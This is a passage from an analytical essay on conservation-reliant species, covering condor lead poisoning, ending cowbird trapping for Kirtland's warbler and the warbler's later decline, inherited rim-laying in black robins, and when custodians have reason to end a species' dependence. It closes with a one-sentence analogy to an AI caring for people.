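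Even these figures are probably too low, because a condor's blood loses half its lead in 13 days and about 95% in eight weeks. Two blood tests a year can therefore detect poisoning from less than a third of the year. Feathers record lead exposure as they grow, and they showed exposure 1.4 to 14.4 times higher than the blood tests did.

Even a small share of contaminated carcasses can expose most condors to lead. If one carcass in 200 contains lead, a condor that feeds on n carcasses has a 1 − 0.995ⁿ chance of eating from at least one contaminated carcass. For 400 carcasses in ten years, that chance is 87%. Finkelstein and colleagues put the ten-year risk at 85% to 98%, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Lead poisoning blocks recovery of California condor population* (2012).

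In the model, full management kept California's condors roughly stable, at a cost of about $5 million a year. If releases stopped but the other care continued, the population would take 1,800 years to reach the target of 150 wild birds in the state. Without treatment for lead, it would shrink by 2% to 12% a year and fall to its 1982 low of 22 birds within 11 to 61 years. These ranges reflect uncertainty about how many poisoned birds would die untreated. Live Science's *Lead Poisoning 'Epidemic' Keeps Condors From Bouncing Back* (2012) describes this decline as the result of ending treatment alone, while UC Santa Cruz describes releases as ending too.

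#### What has changed since

California has passed the target. It had 131 wild condors in May 2012 and 216 at the end of 2025, according to US Fish and Wildlife Service figures in Centrum.cz's *Největší létající pták Ameriky stoupal k vyhynutí. Zachránilo ho 27 posledních jedinců*. But releases more than account for this increase of 85 birds, since managers released about 16 a year in the state from 2014 to 2022, or some 144 in total.

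The more recent models are less favourable than the one from 2012. Using data up to 2018, Bakker and colleagues (2024) estimated λ in California at 1.029 with releases and 0.996 without releases or help at nests, although the uncertainty around the second figure includes slight growth. Using data up to 2023, Bakker, Doak and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach for endangered species*, estimated it at 0.971 without releases. The two models use different methods, so part of the drop may not be a real decline. Vets treated poisoned birds throughout both periods, so λ would be lower still without any care.

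The 2026 study also included a rough control group, a flock in Baja California, Mexico, that has almost no deaths from lead. Its λ without releases is 1.017. The flock is small, and Mexico and California differ in other ways, but the comparison supports the view that the condor could sustain itself if people stopped using lead ammunition. Like salmon that cannot pass a dam, the condor is conservation-reliant largely because of what people other than its custodians choose to do.

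California banned lead ammunition for hunting in the condor's range from 2008 and for all wildlife across the state from 2019, but poisoning still increased. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the average bird in the central California flock ate 3.8 contaminated meals a year before 2008 and 9.4 after 2019. They found that people were shooting more wild pigs and that the condors had become wilder, ranging further and eating less often at feeding stations. Visits to the stations fell by 52% in the central flock and 85% in the southern one. After allowing for these changes, the researchers found that both the bans and efforts to persuade hunters to switch ammunition had reduced lead in the birds. Condors that find their own food rely less on their keepers for meals but need more treatment from them.

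Reducing lead poisoning helps more than releasing more birds, and its advantage grows with the population. In the 2024 model, cutting the yearly death rate from lead by one percentage point had the same effect as two or three extra releases a year in a flock of 100, and about seven in a flock of 300. The effect is larger in the bigger flock because one percentage point there is three birds a year instead of one.

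Disease is a more recent danger. In 2023, avian influenza killed or probably killed 21 condors in Arizona and Utah, about a fifth of that flock. The US Department of Agriculture then authorised emergency vaccination, and vets tested the vaccine on black vultures before giving it to condors. Crews already vaccinate condors against other diseases when they trap them for lead tests, so they could give the new vaccine during the same captures.

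Vaccination is valuable because it prevents the occasional disaster, but it makes little difference to λ in an ordinary year. In the 2024 model, catastrophes that each killed 20% of California's condors and occurred every four years on average reduced λ from 1.029 to 1.002 with releases, and from 0.996 to 0.941 without them.

### Why a large population can still be dependent

Suppose a species has 500 birds and its λ is 1.03 under management and 0.95 without it. These figures are illustrative. Under management, the population passes 1,000 in 24 years. Without it, the number after t years is 500 × 0.95ᵗ, which gives 299 birds after ten years, 179 after twenty and just under 50 after forty-five.

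The time it takes to fall from N₀ birds to some lower number N₁ is

t = ln(N₀/N₁) / −ln λ

Because the size of the population enters only through a logarithm, extra birds buy surprisingly little time. Starting with 1,000 birds instead of 500 delays the fall below 50 by only 13 or 14 years. The growth rate without care matters much more:

| λ without care | Years for 500 birds to fall below 50 |
|---|---|
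| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.95 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 11 |

A large population is safer from fires and runs of bad years, but growth under management doesn't show what λ would be without it. A species whose numbers rise by 3% a year under management could be one that no longer needs help, or one that would lose 95% of its birds within sixty years if management stopped.

### Continuous and periodic care

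How long managers can pause care depends on how quickly the threat returns and how much harm it then does. Each hunting season puts new lead into the condors' food, and a badly poisoned bird may not live until the next round of trapping, so crews have to keep testing. They can move birds to prevent inbreeding less often, because a condor generation lasts about 25 years and a few transfers in that time may be enough. Burning pine for Kirtland's warbler is also periodic. Clearing predatory rats from an island is a single job, but someone has to keep watching for new arrivals.

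The California condor population could survive a fairly long pause in management, though many individual birds could not. If a fifth of the 216 wild birds still need treatment each year, as in the 2012 study, one missed year would leave about 43 untreated. At the study's rates of decline, the population would lose between 4 and 26 birds that year and take between 18 and 113 years to fall to 22. If treatment continued and only the releases stopped, the population would shrink by 2.9% a year (λ = 0.971) and reach 22 in about 78 years. If a catastrophe also killed a fifth of the birds every four years, it would reach 22 in about 27 years. These projections are rough because they assume constant rates for decades.

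For the kākāpō, the effect of stopping care depends on which part stops. Pausing feeding between breeding seasons might not reduce the number of chicks, and a pause during a season like 2026 would have mainly affected Whenua Hou. Even if breeding failed completely, the population would take a long time to die out because adults live so long. If no chicks survived and 3% of the adults died each year (again an illustrative figure), 325 birds would take about 61 years to fall to 50.

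A lapse in watching for predators could do harm far more quickly. In the early 1980s, cats on Rakiura were killing roughly half of the monitored kākāpō each year. At that rate, an island with 100 birds would have about six left after four years.

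## What happens when the management stops or slips?

The most direct way to find out whether a species depends on management is to stop some of it and see what happens. Managers rarely try this because they could lose the species, but the managers of Kirtland's warbler did. From 2015 to 2018 they gradually closed the traps that had kept cowbirds away from its nests for more than forty years, and the nests did well without them. By 2025 the number of warblers had fallen by a third, although other management continued. The likely cause was a problem with the planting of pines, the other half of the bird's care.

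### Young pines and cowbirds

Kirtland's warbler nests on the ground beneath the low branches of young jack pines. A stand suits it from about 5 to 23 years of age, after which the trees shed their lower branches and the ground plants that hide the nests thin out. Fire used to create new stands by opening the pines' sealed cones. Fires in the region's jack pine were about 60 years apart on average before people suppressed them and have been about 775 years apart since, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's delisting rule, *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removing the Kirtland's Warbler* (2019). More than 98% of the singing males counted since 1951 were in Michigan's northern Lower Peninsula, so a shortage of young pine there affects almost the whole species.

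Managers now create most of the habitat by felling mature pine and planting seedlings. They largely gave up controlled burning after 1980, when a fire they had lit near Mack Lake escaped, burned 10,500 hectares and more than 40 houses, and killed one person. Logging has therefore mostly replaced the periodic fire that Scott and colleagues listed as the warbler's main need.

Cowbirds were the more obvious threat. Surveyors counted 501 singing male warblers in 1961 and 201 in 1971. By then cowbirds were laying in 69% of warbler nests, and the average nest produced less than one young warbler, according to the US Geological Survey project summary *Terrestrial Native Species and Habitat Restoration*. Trapping began in 1972 and soon cut the share of parasitised nests to about 6%. By 2014 trappers had removed 158,555 cowbirds.

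Nests then produced far more young, but the population stayed at around 200 males for the first 18 years of trapping (Peer, Kus and colleagues, 2020, *Management of the brown-headed cowbird*). It began to grow rapidly only in the late 1980s, when the pines growing back on the Mack Lake burn reached the right age, and it had passed 700 males by 1995. Before the pines reached that age, the extra young presumably had nowhere to breed. Protecting nests raises a population's growth rate (λ) only if there is enough habitat for the young they produce.

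It is therefore uncertain whether trapping saved the warbler. Peer and colleagues suggest that the population may already have stabilised by 1971 at the number its habitat could support, since it did not fall between the 1971 and 1972 counts. One year without a decline is weak evidence, and they still think starting to trap was the right decision. But trapping spread across the whole breeding range within a few years, which left no warblers in areas without trapping for comparison.

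### Closing the traps

The trapping programme ran for 43 years and cost up to $110,000 a year before anyone tested whether the warbler still needed it. At a workshop in 1993, a Fish and Wildlife Service biologist said the agency would like to try trapping less but feared it could not get the money back if cowbirds returned. Peer and colleagues think the test could have come much earlier. Warbler numbers had increased tenfold between 1972 and 2012, and cowbirds would have needed a similar increase to do the same damage, but they had declined.

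Cooper, Rushing and Marra (2019), in *Reducing the conservation reliance of the endangered Kirtland's warbler through adaptive management*, worked with the agencies involved to test the effect of ending cowbird trapping. They reduced trapping across nearly all of the breeding range from 2015 to 2017, using each year's results to plan the next, and stopped it completely in 2018. Over the four years, cowbirds laid in four of the 514 nests they checked, or 0.8%. If those nests were typical, the true rate was probably below 2%. Surveys from 2015 to 2017 detected only 20 cowbirds. In 2018 the team also listened for cowbirds at 250 points and left automatic recorders at 48 sites.

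Cooper and colleagues concluded only that managers could suspend trapping "at least temporarily". Their caution was reasonable, because nobody knows why cowbirds have become scarce in the area. Bird surveys show them declining by 3.7% a year in the warbler's core range, or about 80% over 43 years. They also declined around the Great Lakes and across their whole range, so the traps in Michigan cannot be the only reason. But the decline was steepest in the core range, where managers trapped them, so trapping may have contributed. If it did, cowbirds could slowly increase again now that the traps are closed. In its summary, the USGS therefore expects that some form of cowbird management will remain necessary.

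In *Spatially structured brown-headed cowbird control measures and their effects on Kirtland's warbler*, Margenau, Cooper and colleagues (2022) report that cowbirds and parasitised nests were still rare when they surveyed the area from 2019 to 2021. They also modelled how much parasitism the warblers could withstand under different trapping arrangements. Removing cowbirds everywhere was the safest arrangement, and the number of males did not fall below 1,000 in any run of that model. They saw no need to resume trapping in the short term but recommended doing so if cowbirds increased.

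### The same test in other places

Cowbirds also parasitise the least Bell's vireo, a small songbird that nests in riverside thickets in southern California. Parker, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Developing an adaptive management approach to cowbird control on the Santa Clara*, compared two sites on the Santa Clara River. At the upstream site, contractors ran five traps every April and May, and cowbirds laid in none of the 67 nests monitored in 2016 and 2017. At the downstream site, the researchers removed the regular traps. Cowbirds parasitised none of 5 broods there in 2016, 7 of 50 in 2017 and none of 20 in 2018.

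Even in the worst of those years, the 14% parasitism rate was probably harmless. Earlier research had found that a vireo population can hold steady with up to 30% of its nests parasitised once it has filled its habitat. A working group for the Santa Clara River advised managers to resume trapping if the rate rose above 15% to 20%. It chose this stricter limit because the river's vireos are still increasing and may recolonise other parts of California.

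However, the researchers kept some protection in place at the downstream site. They treated any cowbird eggs they found to prevent them from hatching. In 2018 they also opened a trap for five days to remove two female cowbirds that kept visiting the territories of four vireo pairs. The site had few cowbirds to begin with, since its traps had caught only three females in 2014 and 2015 combined. The study therefore shows that light, targeted control can work where cowbirds are scarce, but it does not show that the vireos can do without any control.

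Parker and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in parasitism between the site with regular traps and the site without them, but they compared only two yearly totals from each, so their test was unlikely to detect one. In the two years when they monitored both sites, cowbirds parasitised 7 of 55 broods at the site without regular traps and none of 67 at the site with them. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, although nests at one site in one year are not fully independent of each other. The traps probably prevented some parasitism, but perhaps not enough to justify their cost. A season of trapping cost $21,100, compared with $16,996 for monitoring nests and using the five-day trap. The traps also caught more than 300 other birds a year, some of which probably lost nests while they were trapped.

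Elsewhere, ending cowbird control had much worse results:

| Place | Bird | Nests parasitised with trapping | After trapping stopped or was reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Michigan | Kirtland's warbler | About 6%, soon after 1972 | Under 1% (2015–2018) |
| Santa Clara River, California | Least Bell's vireo | 0% at the trapped site | 0% to 14% (2016–2018) |
| San Luis Rey River, California | Least Bell's vireo | 19% (1996) | 56% (2003) |
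| Fort Hood, Texas | Black-capped vireo | 7% (2006) | 33% (2009) |

The San Luis Rey figures compare a low year with a high one, so they may exaggerate the change. The Fort Hood result is more convincing because parasitism stayed at or near zero on nearby land where control continued. Managers there concluded that they should keep trapping.

Peer and colleagues attribute the difference between Michigan and Texas mainly to the surrounding land. Cowbirds prefer farmland and cattle pasture, which surround Fort Hood, while the warbler's pines in Michigan stand in a heavily forested region. Removing the cattle near Fort Hood would probably reduce the need for traps, but Peer and colleagues consider it politically unrealistic. Vegetation within a site also matters. On the Santa Clara, more than 90% of the parasitised nests were on sparsely planted ground above the main channel, and dense thickets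 seem to hide nests from cowbirds. Stopping management successfully in one place is therefore weak evidence that managers can stop elsewhere, even for the same species.

### The decline after 2021

When the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service delisted Kirtland's warbler in 2019, its announcement, *Partners celebrate successful recovery of beloved songbird*, described a still-growing population of about 2,000 pairs. The Service's *Kirtland's warbler census shows once-endangered songbird continues to thrive* (2021) reported 2,245 pairs in the 2021 census, more than double the recovery goal of 1,000.

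In the next census, in June 2025, surveyors found 1,477 pairs in Michigan and 12 in Wisconsin. Michigan's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) announced the total of 1,489 in *Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team addresses decline in songbird's population* (2025), before Ontario had reported its figures. The final count was 1,522, according to *KW Observer* (2025), the newsletter of the Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team, the group of agencies and charities that manages the bird. The population had fallen 32% in four years, a λ of about 0.91. At that rate, it would drop below 1,000 pairs in a little over four more years. The DNR expects the decline to continue for a few years and accepts that numbers could fall below 1,000 before recovering.

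The number of breeding pairs may be lower than the census suggests, because surveyors count singing males and assume that each has a mate. Cooper, Haradon and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary evaluation of habitat use, pairing rate, and reproductive success*, cite an estimate from 2017 to 2019 that more than 32% of males may fail to find a mate. If that share still holds, 1,522 males would mean at most about 1,035 pairs. Surveyors made the same assumption in earlier censuses, so any error affects the estimated size of the population more than its estimated trend.

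#### A gap in the ages of the trees

The DNR's main explanation is a shortage of young jack pine, which it traces to how managers planted the trees. When they began planting intensively in the late 1980s, they spaced the seedlings closely because dense stands make better nesting habitat. But stands that dense take at least 60 years before their timber can be sold, and managers had relied on selling mature pine to make room for new seedlings and pay for planting them. By 2025, most of the management areas contained stands aged 30 to 40, which were too old for the warblers but not yet saleable.

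The original planners had assumed that loggers would harvest the pines every 45 to 50 years. A rough calculation shows how much the longer wait matters. If managers cut and replant the same area every year, the land can support about

pairs = (land ÷ years between harvests) × years each stand is usable ÷ land per pair

Managers have about 88,800 hectares in Michigan, and each pair uses about 15 hectares of suitable habitat. If each stand is usable for 15 years, the land supports about 1,780 pairs when stands are harvested every 50 years and 1,480 when they are harvested every 60. If each stand is usable for only ten years, those numbers fall to about 1,180 and 990. By these estimates, the 2,245 pairs were more than an even harvest cycle could support, so some decline was likely even without a planting problem.

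But the stands are not evenly spread across ages. The oldest intensively planted stands will not reach 60 years old until the late 2040s, and there is too little older timber to cut until then. Michigan Public (2025), a public radio network, describes this as a gap of about 20 years in the cycle of cutting and planting. The DNR notes that managers had fewer opportunities to create habitat over the previous decade, so the shortage probably began before the warbler was delisted. The census did not show the shortage for years because stands planted earlier were still the right age for the warbler.

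The managers cared for the warblers throughout, but their method was flawed. Dense planting gave the birds good habitat for decades but delayed the timber sales that were supposed to pay for more of it. If the shortage of new habitat continues, it could still become a lapse, meaning an interruption of management long enough to endanger a dependent population.

The DNR says only that habitat is the likely cause, which is plausible, but other things may have contributed. In 2023 a hailstorm destroyed half of the seedlings at a nursery growing them for the programme. Hurricanes during migration and dry winters in the Bahamas, where the warblers winter, also kill birds. Cowbirds may also have contributed, since the nest checks by Margenau and colleagues ended in 2021, the year of the last high count.

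#### Trying to close the gap

The managers plan to stop waiting for all the trees to mature. They will cut some stands in the 20- and 30-year age classes as well as those that have reached 60, and sell what they can of the younger wood as mulch or fuel. They can also shred young trees with a machine called a masticator and start again. They will leave the 40-year-old stands until they are worth selling, because cutting them now would only prolong the gap. The DNR is also considering more controlled burning and cheaper natural regrowth.

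Some of the new methods may produce worse habitat. In 2015, Michigan's foresters began mixing red pine, which is worth more as timber, into some plantings. Cooper and colleagues (2024) compared one mixed stand with a neighbouring jack pine stand of the same age. In the mixed stand, 7 of 17 males (41%) found no mate, compared with 7 of 44 (16%) in the jack pine. Pairs that nested did about equally well in both. The study covered only one stand of each kind in a single year, but it shows how counting males could miss a problem with a new kind of planting.

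It will take years to find out whether the plan works. Bloom (2026) reports in *Checking Up on Kirtland's Warblers in Michigan* that new plantings take about five years to become usable and that the next full census is not due until 2029. That census will mostly reflect planting done by 2024. In the *KW Observer* (2026), the Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team announced a trial site with different planting densities for 2027, but it will not be ready for warblers until about 2032.

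### How long does a withdrawal test need to run?

Withdrawing care can show whether a recovery plan's assumptions are right. The warbler's managers had long expected to trap cowbirds forever, which would have been enough to class the bird as conservation-reliant in a count based on recovery plans, like the one behind the 84% figure. When managers closed the traps, the warbler managed without them for at least four nesting seasons. At Fort Hood, a similar test confirmed that the vireos still needed help. Tests can also show which kinds of care a species still needs, as in Michigan, where managers stopped trapping but kept planting.

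Tests of reducing care are only safe under certain conditions. Peer and colleagues recommend them once managers have restored the habitat and the population has grown substantially, so that it can survive a bad result. Managers should also reduce care in steps, monitor closely and be ready to resume. Both the Michigan and Santa Clara studies worked roughly this way. A similar test would be much harder to justify for condors with lead poisoning, because birds would have to die to provide the answer.

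A test also has to last longer than the delay between stopping management and seeing the damage. Cowbirds lay in warbler nests every summer, so closing the traps can have a visible effect within one season, but the full effect may take longer. At Fort Hood, parasitism took three years to rise from 7% to 33%, and on the San Luis Rey the highest rate came four years after trapping stopped.

With planting, the delay is much longer. Suppose managers have stands of every age, warblers use those aged 6 to 20, and all planting stops. The amount of habitat stays the same for the first six years, because seedlings already in the ground keep growing into habitat as older stands grow out of it. After ten years, 73% of the habitat remains. After fifteen years 40% is left, and after twenty-one years there is none. A four-year trial like the one with the traps would show no loss of habitat, and managers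 might conclude that the warblers did not need planting. If they waited until the census fell before planting again, new habitat would take about another six years to grow, and more of the old would disappear in the meantime.

When management takes this long to have an effect, managers can learn more from the age of the trees than from the number of birds. Cooper and colleagues (2024) raised doubts about the planting programme before the 2025 census, partly because there might not be enough land to let stands mature while still meeting the yearly habitat targets. The DNR also expected the decline. Foresters can already estimate how much nesting habitat there will be in 2031, because most of the trees that will provide it are already growing.

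## Can a species be freed from its dependence, or does care deepen it?

Care can make a population need more care. If managers rescue young that would have died because of an inherited defect, the survivors can pass the defect on. Natural selection would have kept it rare through those deaths, but the rescue prevents them, an effect biologists call relaxed selection. In time the defect can become so common that the population cannot survive without the rescue. The black robin, a small songbird of the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, came close to that point in the 1980s.

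### Eggs on the rim

By the 1970s, habitat loss and introduced predators had confined the black robin to one tiny island. Kennedy (2009), in *Extinction vulnerability in two small, chronically inbred populations*, describes how managers moved the last seven birds to neighbouring Mangere Island in 1976 and 1977, hoping that better forest would be enough to save them. They then mostly left the robins alone, and by 1980 only five remained. Every black robin alive today descends from one pair among them, Old Blue and Old Yellow.

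Managers then began giving the first eggs each female laid to other species to raise. Losing those eggs made the female lay again. Chatham Island warblers raised no brood beyond 11 days. Tomtits did much better, but managers had culled the tomtits on Mangere before moving the robins there, because they feared the two species would compete. They therefore carried eggs 15 km by boat to tomtits on Rangatira Island, where they also founded a second robin population. When the intensive programme ended in 1990, 113 robins were alive.

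During those years, some females laid eggs on the rim of the nest instead of inside. They did not incubate these eggs, and any that stayed on the rim failed to hatch. Every egg mattered, so staff pushed them into the nest or moved them to a tomtit's nest, where they could develop normally.

*Human-Assisted Spread of a Maladaptive Behavior in a Critically Endangered Bird* (Massaro, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2013) traces rim laying through the programme's records. Old Blue laid normally. In 1984, one of the five females laid a single rim egg. By 1989, 18 of 35 females (51%) were laying on the rim, and rim eggs made up a fifth of that year's eggs. Staff stopped moving rim eggs in 1990. From 2007 to 2011, an average of 9% of monitored females on Rangatira still laid them. Without help, those females fledged an average of 0.50 chicks per nest, compared with 1.03 for the others.

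If every female had laid on the rim, ending the help would have roughly halved the number of young. In the earlier example of a steady population, halving the number of daughters fledged lowers λ from 1.00 to 0.90. Selection could not have removed the trait, because there would have been no birds without it to outbreed those that had it.

#### Is the habit inherited?

Massaro and colleagues had a family tree of the entire breeding population from 1980 to 1989. They compared 64 versions of a single-gene explanation, varying which gene variants the founders carried, whether one copy of the rim-laying variant was enough to cause rim laying, and whether the gene was on a sex chromosome. Only five versions could have produced the observed pattern. The best-supported version had a 98% probability relative to the others compared. In that version, one copy is enough, Old Yellow carried one, and Old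 Blue carried none.

Each of the pair's daughters would then have had a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. None of the four laid on the rim, which would happen one time in sixteen, but 15 of the 24 granddaughters did. Under this model, those 15 must have inherited the variant from their fathers, who were either sons of the original pair or Old Yellow, since he also bred with two of his daughters.

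The trait did not need any advantage to spread this far. One of the founding pair's four copies of the gene was the rim-laying variant. At that frequency, if birds mate at random, 1 − 0.75² = 44% of females carry at least one copy. Moving the eggs removed the penalty for rim-laying, so the variant could then become more common by chance. Massaro and colleagues estimate that it had risen to about 37% of copies by the end of 1989.

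A rough calculation also fits the later decline. Let p be the variant's share of all copies and f = 1 − (1 − p)² the share of females that carry it. Let w be a rim-layer's output relative to a normal female's, about 0.49 from the fledging figures. Males carry the variant at no cost, so its share in the next generation is

p′ = ½ [p + wp ÷ (1 − (1 − w)f)]

The share of females affected falls from 51% to 9% in about eight generations. At two years per generation, that would take 16 years and end in 2006. If the variant harmed males as much as females, about four generations would be enough. The real birds did not mate at random and their generations overlapped, so the close match with the 2007–11 figure is partly luck.

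The 98% figure comes from comparing genetic explanations only with each other. To test whether the habit ran in families at all, the researchers compared the real pattern with random rearrangements of it, and the result was significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.037). The rise and fall of the habit is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff stopped taking clutches at about the same time as they stopped moving rim eggs. If the disturbance from taking clutches had somehow caused rim-laying, the habit would also have faded afterwards, though this would less easily explain why the pattern matched the family tree.

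Some of the fathers in the family tree could be wrong, which matters for a model in which the variant reached the granddaughters through males. *Genomic trajectories of a near-extinction event in the Chatham Island black robin* (von Seth, van der Valk and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 20% of black robin chicks have a father other than their mother's partner. However, the estimate comes from the later, larger population and may not apply to the handful of birds in the early 1980s. Von Seth and colleagues still treat rim-laying as genetic, which is the most likely explanation, although neither team has identified the gene.

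### How general is the problem?

Pascoal, Shimadzu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect in an experiment with burying beetles, which raise their young on a small carcass and normally feed and guard them after hatching. In *Parental care results in a greater mutation load*, they kept two populations with this care and two without it for 20 generations. They then mated brothers with sisters in lines from each population, because inbreeding exposes hidden harmful mutations.

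All the inbred lines eventually died out. When the researchers withheld care, half the lines whose ancestors had received care died out one generation sooner than half the lines whose ancestors had not. When parents provided care, the difference disappeared. Care had apparently let harmful mutations build up while hiding their effects. The difference was small and came from only two populations of each kind, but the experiment separates the effects of past and present care, which nobody can do with black robins.

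*The evolutionary demise of a social interaction*, a study of how the beetles lost behaviour connected with care, reports very high larval mortality in the first few generations without care. It suggests that selection quickly removed larvae that could not feed themselves. Managers responsible for only five robins could not have accepted the losses that a laboratory can.

Captivity can relax the selection a species faces in the wild, and it can also select for traits suited to captivity. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning*, a study of a hatchery for the endangered delta smelt, distinguishes these two effects. *Population correlates of rapid captive-induced maladaptation in a wild fish* notes that harmful changes can appear within one or two captive generations. The domestic silkworm is an extreme case. Yong (2014) points out in *In Saving A Species,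 You Might Accidentally Doom It* that after 5,000 years of human care, the adult moths cannot fly or feed themselves. Silk producers, however, bred the moths for silk and had no interest in keeping them fit for the wild.

Evidence from other wild birds is mixed. The Seychelles magpie-robin accumulated more harmful mutations as its numbers recovered, and *When birds of a feather flock together* suggests that intensive management may have weakened selection against them. In black robins, von Seth and colleagues compared 17 genomes from before the population crash with 35 modern ones. The modern birds were three to four times as inbred and more often had two copies of a harmful variant, but they did not carry more harmful variants overall. The robins' ancestors may have lost many of the most harmful variants over thousands of generations on small islands.

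Whether care deepens dependence varies with the kind of help. Treating a condor for lead poisoning protects it from a threat that the species is unlikely to evolve resistance to. Moving an egg from the rim of a nest into the cup compensates for a fault in the bird's own behaviour that selection would otherwise keep rare. The risk of deepening dependence is greatest when the population is small and the help continues for many generations.

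Managers can reduce the risk without letting the population die. They can help every individual while the population is dangerously small, then withdraw the help that hides inherited faults, as happened with the robins. *Using Fitness Surfaces to Better Link Conservation Breeding Programmes With Wild Population* recommends that breeding programmes also monitor the traits most likely to evolve and to affect survival or breeding. Rim-laying would have been one of these traits. According to von Seth and colleagues, there were 298 black robins by 2021. The birds no longer need anyone to move their eggs, but both of their islands still have to stay free of introduced predators.

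### Routes to independence

The surest way to end a species' dependence is to eliminate the threat. People cleared foxes from the Aleutian goose's nesting islands and moved geese to islands where they had died out. Counts rose from about 800 birds in 1975 to 37,000 by 2001, when the goose was delisted. A fox-free island stays safe unless somebody brings foxes back, so the work can end even though the goose is no better at surviving foxes than before.

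Golden eagles settled on California's Channel Islands in the 1990s, living partly on feral pigs, and killed so many island foxes that only 15 were left on San Miguel Island. Managers moved the eagles to the mainland, eradicated the pigs and restored bald eagles, which help keep golden eagles away. They also bred foxes in captivity during this work. The US Fish and Wildlife Service delisted three of the island subspecies in 2016, only twelve years after listing them. Managers could stop the captive breeding because they had dealt with the cause of the decline, but they still monitor the foxes and vaccinate some against disease.

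Some species also find a way to live among people. Peregrine falcons now live in cities, where no conservation agency has to maintain their habitat, though urban habitat would not have been enough while DDT was in use. Carroll and colleagues describe the falcon as the kind of species the Endangered Species Act was designed for, because new pesticide rules could address its main threat. City falcons still benefit from the offices people build and the pigeons they feed, but people do these things for their own reasons, and the falcons do not rely on anyone continuing to care about them.

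Breeding for disease resistance changes the species itself. Port-Orford-cedar, a conifer of Oregon and northern California, suffers from an introduced root disease that spreads in water and in mud on vehicles. Since the 1990s, foresters have exposed material from thousands of trees to the disease and bred from the most resistant, and they now plant the seedlings in the wild. The IUCN moved the tree from Vulnerable to Near Threatened in 2013, partly because of better management. The seedlings are not immune, however, and the pathogen could evolve to overcome their resistance.

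This is the opposite of moving rim eggs, because the foresters deliberately expose each generation to the threat and discard the trees that fail. It works for a tree that produces thousands of seeds. Condors breed too slowly to replace the losses, even if some birds tolerated lead better than others.

A species can also stop needing one kind of care while still needing another. Kirtland's warbler, for example, managed without cowbird traps but still needed young pines. Such a species moves only part of the way up the recovery continuum.

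### Dependence by choice

Many species, like the salmon behind the Columbia River dams, face threats that people could remedy but choose not to. Carroll and colleagues compared these species with those whose threats have no known remedy. They looked at one form of care, moving animals between populations that roads, farms, dams or hunting have separated.

The wolverine belongs mainly in the group without a remedy. It depends on snow, and a warming climate is breaking up its snowy habitat, which no wildlife agency can restore. Grey wolves and grizzly bears, by contrast, could move between populations if people tolerated them in the land between. For the Concho water snake of Texas, the obstacle is the cost of removing barriers to its movement.

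How much immigration a population needs depends on its biology. A common rule of thumb is at least one successfully breeding immigrant per generation, though some researchers recommend more than ten. Usually only one pair in a wolf pack breeds, so several wolves may have to arrive for one to contribute any young. Trucking in wolves could supply the missing genes, but people would have to keep doing it. Wolves can travel more than 800 km, so protecting their route would let them arrive on their own.

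The wolves' reliance on the truck would then be the custodian's choice. If a species would still be dependent without financial or political obstacles, as the black-footed ferret would be because of plague, the limit is technical. If the dependence would end, the custodian has decided that continuing care is preferable to the expense and political conflict of ending it. "The custodian" can be misleading here because the biologists who move salmon do not own the dams and may have no power to remove them. That choice belongs to society as a whole.

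That choice may be reasonable. A dam can supply electricity to a city, and people are entitled to weigh that against wild salmon. Carroll and colleagues object to presenting such a decision as a biological fact about the species.

They accuse federal agencies of doing this to justify delisting. They found five uses of the term "conservation-reliant" in the Fish and Wildlife Service's recovery and delisting documents, and in four of them the Service was defending the delisting of species that would still need people to move them. In 2007 the Service called the Yellowstone grizzly conservation-reliant and proposed moving bears in if natural contact with other populations did not return. A court overturned that delisting for other reasons, but did not think the genetic concern was enough to keep the bears on the list.

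The Service was inconsistent about wolves. In 2009 it described human intervention to maintain recovered populations as "a well-accepted practice". After critical comments, it said in 2012 that people would seldom, if ever, need to move wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains, and that the wolves would not become conservation-reliant. Yet it cited the loss of natural movement between populations as a main reason for proposing to list the wolverine, although it had treated the same problem as compatible with ending protection for wolves.

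Five documents are a small sample, and several of the paper's six authors worked for organisations that campaign or litigate over endangered species. The Service could also fairly reply that thousands of wolves need not stay on an emergency list because they might lose genetic diversity many decades from now. But the grizzly case supports the charge. Scott and colleagues had introduced conservation reliance to describe species that need care after delisting, and the Service used it as a reason not to restore the conditions in which the bears could manage alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that such populations are less resilient because a bad year for the agency can harm the animals.

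### When does a custodian have reason to end the dependence?

Money can favour either course. Suppose moving animals costs $100,000 a year and a permanent wildlife crossing would cost $2 million (both figures are invented). A custodian that discounts future costs at rate r should value an endless yearly cost a at

a ÷ r

At a 3% discount rate, the transfers cost $3.3 million in today's money, so the $2 million crossing is cheaper. At 7%, they cost $1.4 million, and it is cheaper to keep moving the animals. An agency that considers only a five-year budget compares $500,000 of transfers with the full cost of construction. A custodian therefore has more reason to end the dependence if it expects to care for the species for a long time and gives weight to distant costs.

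The calculation changes again if care might fail. If the chance of a serious lapse is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A custodian that wants the species to survive should therefore pay extra to remove that risk, though one concerned only with meeting this year's obligations has little reason to do so.

The custodian may also lack the means or the motive to end a species' dependence because other people bear the costs and receive the benefits. Removing a dam would help the salmon and save the expense of moving them by barge, but electricity customers and shippers would lose out. They have reason to prefer the barges, because the case for removing the dam is weaker as long as the barges keep the fish alive. Managers can have their own reasons to continue. The warbler's trappers put off testing whether they could stop, partly because they feared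 losing their funding for good, which is a sensible fear if the species might need it again.

Delisting creates a different temptation because it returns the main responsibility for a species to the states. A federal agency can record a success and reduce its own duties while the animals still need help, so it has reason to declare their dependence acceptable, whether or not it has ended. Rewarding agencies for how fast a species' population would be expected to grow without care, as well as for its size, would weaken that temptation, though the growth rate is much harder to measure.

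Expense often pushes custodians towards making a species independent. Yong notes that programmes like the black robin's are laborious and cannot go on forever. But once a biologist is at the nest, pushing an egg in from the rim takes almost no effort, and each rescue looks obviously worthwhile. Such cheap help can continue for generations without anyone having a financial reason to question it. An AI that could look after people at negligible cost would likewise save almost nothing by making them self-sufficient, so it would need some other reason to want their independence.

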